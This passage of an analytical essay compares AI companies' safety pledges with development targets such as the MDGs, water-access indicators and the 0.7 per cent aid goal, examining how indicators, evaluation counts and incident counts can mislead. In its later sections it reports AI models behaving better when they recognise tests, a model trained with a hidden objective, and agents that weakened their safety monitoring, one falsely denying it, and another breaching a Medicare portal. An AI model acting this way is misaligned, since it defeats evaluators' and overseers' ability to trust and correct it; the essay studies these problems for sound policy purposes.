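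The evidence on the SDGs is weaker still. In 2022, the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues found that the goals' political effects were mostly limited to how people talk. Changes in how people talk can come before changes in laws and budgets, and the SDGs were then less than halfway through their term. But a company that describes its work in the language of a safety pledge has not yet shown that the pledge changed the work.

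### What the numbers drew attention away from

A target can speed up progress on what it measures and slow progress on something else. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) summarises 11 case studies, each of a different Millennium Development Goal or target. The studies examined the origins of each one, its effects on global policy and debate, and other indicators that might have worked better. Many of the targets helped to build political support, while others were "poor cousins" that made little difference. All 11 diverted attention from other important objectives.

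Incentives are part of the explanation, because governments and donors work on what others will judge them by. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also describe a "knowledge effect", in which an indicator gradually redefines the idea it was meant to represent. The Millennium Declaration itself included only one explicit indicator, the share of people living on less than a dollar a day. An official who spends 15 years trying to lower that share could easily come to think of poverty as a lack of income, and pay less attention to people who earn two dollars a day but have no school or clinic.

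The way governments used the MDGs made this worse. The UN introduced them in 2001 to "harmonize reporting" on the Declaration. By 2005, the UN was treating them in its reports as planning targets and urging countries to redesign their national strategies around them. A short list is fine for reporting, since nobody expects it to cover everything, but it makes a poor plan because whatever it omits may get no money.

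The finding that all 11 targets diverted attention is less damning than it sounds, because any priority takes attention from something else. The project also began from a concern about distortion, so its researchers were looking for it. They could not observe what governments would have done without the MDGs, so the case studies are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how large it was. If the alternative to a narrow child mortality target was neglect of child health, the narrow target was well worth having.

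### Scoring the White House promises

The White House commitments mostly came without numbers, so outsiders later had to supply the indicators, much as the statisticians did for the SDGs. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the commitments' wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

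That made 480 decisions. For each one, the researchers searched for documents that the company had published by the end of 2024. The company got a point if these showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the evidence was insufficient or the search found nothing.

The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. That count includes Palantir, but a detailed table in the same study gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average only to 23 per cent.

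These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero. It may have good reason to keep the details from potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators through public disclosure, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

Companies can also earn points without doing much. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images. Many companies got these points because they made no audio or image models. All 16 got a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection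 of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

The study also gives a rough measure of how vague the promises were. Two researchers scored every company separately and, before discussing their differences, agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent. If both had awarded points at random at the average rate of 53 per cent, they would still have agreed about half the time. So even with written criteria and the same evidence, they got only about halfway from chance to full agreement. A company and its critics, who have opposite interests, would presumably agree less often.

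### Scoring the safety frameworks

Safety frameworks ought to be more precise than the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

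Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so impossible criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. A complete definition states how severe a harm would be and how high a probability of it the company will accept. Some frameworks give the severity but not the probability. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one in a million or a one in a hundred chance of causing such a disaster.

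Suppose a company did promise to keep the yearly chance below one in 100,000. No one could confirm a figure that small from experience, so in the UN's terms it would be a Tier III number. It would still be useful. The company would have to explain why it believed its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would notice if it later raised the figure to one in 1,000.

Some frameworks already contain numbers that are easier to work with. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. But no company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

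The frameworks also have a blind spot like the one in the MDGs. Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. None scored above 10 per cent on having a process to find other kinds. The lists may not have caused this neglect, but a team that has to report on listed risks has little reason to look for others.

A framework's score is little evidence that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores do not measure quality either, so a company can score well for setting a threshold that is far too high. Anthropic's and G42's scores need extra caution, because Anthropic replaced the framework that was scored in February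 2026, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

### Why the rankings differ

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises | Content of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
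| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The scores are so far apart mainly because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for a minimum of public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues reserved full marks for exemplary practice. The scores of 53 and 18 per cent do not measure what share of its promises a company kept or how safe it is.

The order is more stable. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both lists, and Nvidia and Cohere are at the bottom of both. Most of the disagreement is in the middle. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20, while AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 20 per cent to 5. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also places Google DeepMind above Meta.

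Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each index counts. Theirs covers only the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster might unfold and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's makes more use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two indexes also give credit for work such as safety research and model cards.

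The ranking also depends on the weights. The framework study gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Meta scores 23, 27, 20 and 15 in these areas, and Google DeepMind scores 22, 21, 27 and 12. If treating risks counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, by about 22 to 21. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so a one-point lead means little.

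In the White House study, each of the 30 indicators counts equally. Four cover watermarking and three cover the protection of model weights, so a company could score 90 per cent with no evidence that it protects its weights. Anyone concerned about theft would learn more from those three indicators than from the total.

### Vague promises and narrow ones

The White House commitments say that companies will give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks when they design their red-teaming. A company could claim to have done this after asking one chemist to spend an afternoon on the subject. If it instead promised 200 hours of red-teaming by trained biologists, it would break the promise if its records showed only 150. But it could still reach 200 hours by having the biologists ask the same easy questions for weeks.

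Outsiders can learn more about a company from a precise promise than from a vague one. Suppose they think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Both kinds will claim to have kept a vague promise, and nobody can refute them, so the chance that the company is careful stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose that 90 per cent of careful companies would meet the precise promise, but only 30 per cent of careless ones would. If the company meets it, the chance that it is careful rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If it fails, the chance drops to 12.5 per cent.

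Once careless companies find the easy way to reach 200 hours, perhaps 80 per cent of them will meet the promise too. When a company meets it, the chance that the company is careful then rises to only about 53 per cent, so the precise promise is hardly more informative than the vague one. It may do more harm than the vague one, because people who have not noticed the change will still believe the figure is 75 per cent.

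California's law makes vague commitments more attractive, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A state that punishes companies for breaking their own promises therefore also needs to require a minimum of precision in those promises. Public rankings that reward firm wording also encourage precision, but only among companies that care about their rank.

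Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion. It would be safer to treat the evidence as necessary rather than sufficient. The company would promise a serious search, lasting at least 200 hours, for ways its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A reviewer who found 200 hours of repeated questions could then conclude that the company had reached the number but broken the promise. The MDGs also set broad goals above their numbers, and the numbers often replaced those goals in practice, so this wording will help only if someone outside the company can see the records and publish that conclusion.

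## Whether the indicator measures the risk

A company can make a precise commitment, keep it and open its records to a reviewer, yet the number it reports may still have little to do with the danger. An indicator's validity is how closely it tracks what it stands in for. Checking validity requires measuring that directly, at least in a sample, and comparing the two. Water researchers did this for one of the Millennium Development Goals just as the UN was celebrating it.

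### Safe water and "improved" water

MDG Target 7c was to halve the share of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water between 1990 and 2015. Hardly any country had tested enough water to know that share. WHO and UNICEF, which tracked the target together, relied instead on surveys and censuses that asked households where they got their water. Piped water, boreholes, covered wells, protected springs and rainwater counted as "improved" sources, while open wells, unprotected springs and rivers did not. A covered well keeps out more dirt than an open one, but recording that a household uses one does not show whether the water is free of bacteria.

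On 6 March 2012 the two agencies announced that the world had met the target five years early (PAHO, 2012). By the end of 2010, 89 per cent of people used an improved source, one point above the target. The agencies cautioned that they could not measure water quality worldwide. Eight days later, Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, estimated how accounting for water quality would change the result.

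Onda and colleagues started with a survey that had tested about 1,600 improved sources in each of five countries (Ethiopia, Jordan, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Tajikistan) for bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. Nearly all of Jordan's piped water passed, but only 77 per cent of Nigeria's did. Only a third of Nicaragua's improved sources without a household pipe passed. The researchers then used national characteristics such as income, rainfall and quality of government to predict the results for other countries. They concluded that about 1 billion people with improved sources were getting contaminated water. Adding the 783 million who had no improved source gave about 1.8 billion people with unsafe water.

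| | People without an improved source | People using unsafe water, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2010 | 783 million | 1.8 billion |
| Share in 1990 (baseline) | 23% | 37% |
| Target for 2015 (half the baseline) | 12% | 18% |
| Share in 2010 | 11% | 28% |
| Result in 2010 | Target met | 10 points short |
| Projection for 2015 | 8% | 26%, or 8 points short |

The correction removes less of the progress than the last rows suggest. Over 20 years, the official share fell by 12 points and the corrected share by 9. The world missed the corrected target mainly because the corrected share started higher, at 37 per cent, and halving it would have taken a fall of about 19 points.

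Even the 9 points are uncertain, because Onda and colleagues had no water tests from 1990. They assumed that each type of source was as dirty then as in 2004 and 2005, so their trend reflects only people moving from one type to another. They also predicted water quality for most of the world from tests in five countries, which is a weak basis. They estimated that 0.75 to 1.6 billion people used improved sources that were contaminated, a range that leaves out sampling error in the original survey. But even at the low end, more than a fifth of the world would have had unsafe water in 2010, too many to meet the target.

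Bain, Cronk and colleagues (2014) later used far more data in *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water*. They drew on 345 studies and about 133,000 water samples, and also arrived at 1.8 billion people, or 26 per cent of the world, for 2012. This is not fully independent confirmation, because they adapted Onda's method and used the same national characteristics, but the result no longer depends on five countries.

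The indicator did track risk to some extent. A companion review, *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014), found that the odds of contamination were 0.15 times as high for improved sources as for unimproved ones. If 80 per cent of a district's open wells were contaminated (odds of 4 to 1), this would imply that about 38 per cent of its improved sources were too (odds of 0.6 to 1). A government that replaced open wells with covered ones therefore probably made people safer. But in 38 per cent of the studies of improved sources, at least a quarter of the samples were contaminated. The indicator could help identify which of two wells was probably safer, but it was far too weak to show that billions of people had safe water.

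### A better indicator and a worse score

The SDGs kept the old categories but added tests. Target 6.1 is universal access to safe and affordable drinking water by 2030, and its indicator is the share of people with "safely managed" water. The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) defines this as water from an improved source that is on the premises, available when people need it, and compliant with WHO standards for faecal bacteria, arsenic and fluoride.

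Access to water looks much worse under the new indicator. The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of people had at least a "basic" supply in 2024, meaning an improved source within a 30-minute round trip, but only 74 per cent had safely managed water. That left 2.1 billion people without safely managed water. The share with it was 68 per cent in 2015 and will reach only 77 per cent by 2030 at the current pace. The United Nations' *Clean water and sanitation* (2026) still gives 74 per cent as the latest figure.

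The programme scores a country by its lowest result on the three requirements rather than the average, a method that is useful for AI pledges too. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people have an improved source at home, 90 per cent have one that works when they need it, and 60 per cent have one with clean water. The country scores 60, and laying more pipes will not raise the score until the water is cleaner.

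The lowest score can still overstate how many people in a country have safely managed water. In this example, 20, 10 and 40 per cent of people fail the three requirements, so the lowest score is 60 per cent. If these are all different people, 70 per cent fail at least one and only 30 per cent have safely managed water. This may help to explain why a study described in Vonarburg (2024), *Four billion people estimated to lack safe drinking water services*, put the number of people without it above 4 billion in 2020, more than twice the WHO and UNICEF figure. Semafor's *Global access to safe drinking water may be significantly overestimated* reports that Esther Greenwood, who led the study, attributes the difference partly to looking at individual households. The study used household surveys from 27 countries and satellite data to make predictions for 135, so its estimate is still a prediction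 for most of those countries.

Water that is clean at the source can also be contaminated as people carry it home, store it and dip cups into it. In Bangladesh, 61 per cent of people used an improved source that was free from faecal bacteria at the point of collection, but only 19 per cent had clean water by the time they drank it. The new indicator is closer than the old one to measuring whether people drink clean water, but it is still a proxy.

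WHO and UNICEF adopted the water indicator before they had complete data. They had estimates for 95 countries in 2017 and for 160 by 2025, although these cover only 72 per cent of the world's population. The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme credits the indicator with much of the growing interest in testing water during household surveys. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues had criticised the MDGs for excluding important aims because data were lacking, and argued that setting goals could lead to better data. The water indicator is good evidence for that. An AI company that says it cannot yet measure a risk well could likewise commit to publishing a rough measure now and improving it.

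### Births in health facilities

India's largest maternal health scheme used a proxy that had good medical reasons behind it. Trained staff can treat many of the complications that kill women in childbirth, so since 2005 the government has paid women to give birth in health facilities. In the states with the worst record, a rural woman received about $31.

The payments had a large effect on the proxy, the share of births in facilities. In *India's Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth*, Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013) report that this share rose from 20 to 49 per cent in five years in nine poor states. But when they compared 284 districts, those with more facility births had only slightly fewer maternal deaths. The correlation was −0.11, so differences in facility births accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in maternal mortality. After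 adjusting for literacy, poverty and other factors, they found no significant relationship.

This comparison looks at districts at one point in time, so it could miss a benefit if the scheme had expanded fastest where childbirth was most dangerous. *An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program* (Ng, Misra and colleagues, 2014) followed one state, Madhya Pradesh, from 2005 to 2010. Facility births rose from 24 to 56 per cent and estimated maternal mortality fell by 12 per cent, but this study also found no significant link between the two. The model's best estimate is that moving every birth into a facility under the scheme would be associated with about 20 per cent fewer maternal deaths, with a range from 36 per cent fewer to 7 per cent more. The study is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit as well as none.

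Some evidence favours the scheme. An early study by Lim and colleagues, which Ng and colleagues summarise, found fewer newborn deaths but no clear fall in maternal deaths. Critics replied that the study's surveys came too soon after the scheme began and misclassified some mothers. A later study of 587 districts, which *Social Assistance Programs and Birth Outcomes* summarises, found no significant effect on newborn deaths after adjusting for other differences. *Pro-poor policies and improvements in maternal health outcomes in India* credits the scheme with a significant contribution to maternal health and notes that it grew from under 1 million mothers to over 10 million. That growth is in the number of payments and does not show whether more women survived.

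The most likely explanation is that many women went to clinics that could not help them in an emergency. Both Randive and Ng point to the quality of care. If this explanation is right, the link between facilities and survival was real where facilities were good, and it weakened when the government paid women to use any facility, whatever its quality.

Maternal deaths are also hard to count, even at the high rates in these states. A survey of 5,000 births in a district with 300 deaths per 100,000 would find about 15, and chance alone could move that anywhere from 7 to 23. The survey could easily miss a fairly large improvement. In *Program evaluation of the Janani Suraksha Yojna*, Ved, Sundararaman and colleagues (2012) looked at facility births and the quality of care, but did not try to measure the effect on deaths.

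### What a count of evaluations leaves out

An AI evaluation, like a birth in a clinic, is easy to record, but its value depends on how well it was done. If a company promises to run 40 evaluations before each release and reports that it did, a reader still cannot tell how likely those tests were to find a serious problem.

The tests may cover the wrong risks. Biology quizzes are easy to run and score, while a realistic test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work can take a team months to build. A company that needs to reach 40 tests will tend to add quizzes. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general ability, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only trained a more capable model. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that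 only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so a difference of two points may be noise.

Tests also overlap. If *n* tests are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

tests with unrelated errors. Forty tests with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 separate tests. Eight with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 4.7. Rewording an old test is the easiest way to increase the count, and it adds almost nothing to what anyone learns.

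A count also leaves out how good the elicitation was. A test adds one to the count even if the company rushed it or wanted a low score.

An indicator can also mislead when the company tests a different version of the model from the one it releases. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said in its system card, its published account of the model's tests, that it had largely fixed the problem by the time of release. That may well be right, but Apollo tested a different version from the one the public got. Such a difference can also make the released model look better than it is. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a popular public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The version that people could download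 ranked far lower.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a good test of the right model can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This matters most for evaluations of what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies or breaks rules, although a model could also hide an ability.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from each group, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

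There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert behaviour across 26 evaluations fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, as Schoen and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They also found that the model misbehaved less when its reasoning showed awareness of a test, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests rather than from better behaviour in general.

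Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's 2025 system card reports that its output referred to the possibility of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside assessor Apollo gave no formal verdict on that model because its output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results would have been weak evidence either way.

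A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its score. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10 per cent of comparable situations in real use, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and follows the rules whenever it recognises one. It will break rules in only 2 per cent of tests. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and the company will report a fourfold improvement although the model breaks rules just as often in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real one.

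A company can reduce this error by building tests from real tasks, suppressing recognition as Anthropic did, and checking what the model does after release. It should also publish how often the model appeared to recognise each test. Counting the model's remarks in transcripts gives only a minimum estimate, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Forty evaluations against eight

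An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose experts agree on four equally serious risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, and sabotage by the model itself. Coverage of a risk is the chance that the company's tests would expose a serious problem if there were one. If each test has a chance *q* of exposing it, and the company runs *k* genuinely different tests, then coverage is

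1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Company A runs 40 evaluations. Its 28 biology tests are so similar that they count as two, and its 12 hacking tests count as one. Elicitation is weak, so q = 0.4. Company B runs eight evaluations, two distinct ones for each risk, with strong elicitation and q = 0.7. Its model recognises half of the sabotage tests and behaves well in those, so q falls to 0.35 for sabotage.

| Risk | Company A: 40 evaluations | Company B: 8 evaluations |
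|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 64% | 91% |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 91% |
| Fraud | 0% | 91% |
| Sabotage | 0% | 58% |
| Average | 26% | 83% |

Company A also tested an earlier version of its model. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a problem in the released version was already present in the earlier one, Company A's average falls to 21 per cent. Company B has run a fifth as many evaluations but has about four times the coverage.

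Company A's missing tests matter more than the overlap among the tests it has. Even if all 40 of its tests were different, its average would be only 40 per cent. They would almost certainly expose any problem with biology or hacking in the version it tested, but it has no tests for the other two risks. The example favours Company B by treating its two tests for each risk as independent. If the second test added nothing to the first, Company B's average would be 61 per cent, which is still far higher than Company A's.

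As with the water indicator, a pledge could use the lowest score instead of the average. Company A would then score zero and Company B 58, and each could raise its score only by improving in its weakest area. But the company must not be free to choose the list of risks, or it could raise its score by dropping sabotage from it.

In practice nobody knows *q*, but developers can estimate it by planting a problem and seeing whether testers find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to discover the hidden aim that a model had been trained to pursue. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Four attempts on one model are too few for a reliable percentage, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Still, a company that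 promised to publish such results would tell outsiders more about its tests than one that promised to run 40 tests.

### Why nobody can simply count catastrophes

A record without disasters is weak evidence that a company's models are safe, as the earlier example of 30 model-years showed, so it is a poor substitute for proxies. Observers would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below one in 1,000 per model. With 50 advanced models in use at a time, that would take 60 years.

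The calculation also assumes that all these models are equally dangerous. Developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so much of the record would come from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. A safe decade would therefore be little evidence that the next release is safe. And if the count did rise from zero to one, the warning would come too late, because the catastrophe would already have happened.

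### Counting incidents

Smaller incidents are more common and could provide an earlier warning, but OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show how hard they are to turn into a score. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

A count of nineteen is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. A chart by month would show fewer incidents in autumn than in spring, but the drop may partly reflect the time companies need to find, investigate and publish a case. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government was not told until September. A count made in July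 from public information would have missed this breach.

Incidents also differ in seriousness. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A simple count treats each case like any other incident. But companies find incidents through monitoring, so an agent that weakens it without anyone noticing will lower the count.

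Suppose Company C has 40 incidents in a year, detects 80 per cent of them and publishes all those it detects, so its count is 32. Company D has 100 incidents, detects 20 per cent and publishes half of those, so its count is 10. Customers and regulators who rank companies by their counts will prefer Company D. If Company C has promised to halve its count, the easiest way is to look for incidents less carefully. OpenAI's 19 cases are therefore not evidence that it is more dangerous than a company that has published none, and treating them that way would discourage further disclosure.

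American aviation deals with this problem partly by protecting people who report. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could similarly protect companies that find and disclose their own incidents, while punishing concealment severely. The protection should not cover the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for a serious breach just by reporting it.

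Testers can also correct the count for missed incidents. If they secretly stage 50 incidents and Company C's monitoring catches 40, its detection rate is about 80 per cent, so the 32 real incidents it detected suggest a true total of about 40. The estimate is reliable only if staged incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones, which is doubtful when an agent is trying to hide what it does. Even so, the correction would reward a company for looking for incidents.

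A pledge on incidents should therefore not set a target for the number of cases. It could instead set targets for the share of staged incidents the company catches and the time it takes to tell those affected. With a limit of even 30 days from discovery, a regulator could ask when OpenAI first knew about the Medicare breach and check whether it told those affected in time.

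## Pledges of effort: red-team hours and shares of spending

A company can promise to spend 500 hours trying to break its own safeguards, even though it cannot honestly promise that nobody will ever break them. Effort is the easiest thing to promise because the company controls it, and the easiest to count because timesheets and invoices already record it. But staff can fill the hours with whatever work is least demanding, as in the earlier model of real and hollow work.

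Effort can still be the right thing to promise when results are uncertain. Suppose a research programme has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem in four years if the company works hard, and a 5 per cent chance if it barely tries. A company that promised a solution would almost certainly break its promise. Outsiders who had thought it 50 per cent likely that the company worked hard would lower that only to about 49 per cent after the failure. They would learn much more from its budget. Likewise, if research takes ten years to produce results, a four-year pledge can only cover the work.

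### The 0.7 per cent aid target

The best-known pledge of effort in development is that rich countries will give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. The UN General Assembly agreed on the figure in 1970, according to the UK government's aid statistics. McArthur explains that the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) tracked aid as a share of income but set no target level for it. At a 2002 summit in Monterrey, Mexico, governments urged rich countries to make "concrete efforts towards" 0.7 per cent. American diplomats had insisted on the word "towards", which would let a country comply by raising its aid from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent.

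Most donors are still far below the target of 0.7 per cent of national income. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts total aid from the main donor countries at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 per cent. If every donor had given 0.7 per cent, the total would have been about $470 billion.

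Some of the $174.3 billion was spent inside the donor countries. Under OECD rules, a government can count as aid some of the cost of supporting refugees at home during their first year. These costs came to $23.0 billion in 2025, or 13.2 per cent of all aid. Without them, aid would have been about 0.23 per cent of income.

Britain spent 0.7 per cent of its national income on aid every year from 2013 to 2020 and wrote the target into law in 2015. The government then lowered the level to 0.5 per cent from 2021, citing the pandemic. The ratio rose to 0.51 per cent in 2022 and 0.58 per cent in 2023 because the government added money for refugees in Britain, which counted as aid. Anyone who followed only the ratio would have thought aid to poor countries was recovering. In 2025 the government decided to cut aid further, to 0.3 per cent by 2027.

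Refugee costs can also make an aid cut look worse than it is. Ireland's aid fell by 22.5 per cent in 2025, but the OECD attributes much of this to lower spending on refugees in Ireland, so the fall overstates how much poor countries lost.

Aid totals also depend on how loans are counted. Since its 2018 figures, the OECD has counted only the "gift portion" of a loan, which reflects how much better its terms are than a commercial loan's. Before that, it counted the cash paid out minus repayments. The new method measures generosity more fairly. It raised the 2025 total by only 1.6 per cent, but it raised Japan's figure by 19.9 per cent and lowered Canada's by 28.5 per cent. The new totals are not comparable with the old ones.

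These rules affect only a small part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.7 per cent. Most donors have openly missed the target rather than meeting it only on paper. The target also seems to have protected Britain's aid budget for eight years, although a government that cared less about aid was able to abandon it quickly.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years but acknowledged that it might not succeed. A pledge of effort made sense given that uncertainty, and OpenAI promised that over four years this work would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

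OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, often on the oldest hardware.

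This is good evidence that the team did not get what it expected, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke its pledge. The company had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work as well. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could also say that it still has time.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the final year. In every version, the percentages refer to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity had then tripled every year (an invented rate), the pledge would have quickly shrunk as a share of its total computing power.

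| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Safety share at 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Safety share at 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Safety share at 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while using less than 1 per cent of its capacity for this research in the fourth year. The reported 1 to 2 per cent is ambiguous for the same reason. If it means 2 per cent of the second year's capacity in the table, that is 6 units, more than the 5 that one reading requires.

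The aid target does not shrink in this way because each year's aid is compared with that year's income. But a fixed amount has advantages. The company knows what it is giving up, and a team of 25 people may not be able to use three times as many chips every year. A company that wants safety research to keep pace with its models should promise a share of current capacity. If it only wants to make sure a team has enough to work with, it should promise a number of chip-hours per quarter, on hardware of a stated quality.

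In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the system covers a tenth of the company's computing, the overhead is 2 per cent of the total. This overhead has the advantage of growing automatically with the risky work, but it would make a poor target. A monitor that caught just as much with 5 per cent overhead would be better, and a company that had pledged 20 per cent would have no reason to build it.

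### Proposals for a safety share

Several people have recently proposed that companies again pledge a share of their computing power, this time with clearer definitions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and cap the share that goes to capabilities research, which makes models more powerful.

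A cap on capabilities research is harder to game than a minimum for safety research because much research improves both capabilities and safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it safer and more useful. Under a minimum, a company would call this safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities against the cap, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot define capabilities research precisely, so companies and auditors would still argue about borderline projects.

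However, a company could meet the cap without doing any more safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of capacity. Most of the freed capacity goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Other research, which includes safety, rises only from 4 to 11 per cent.

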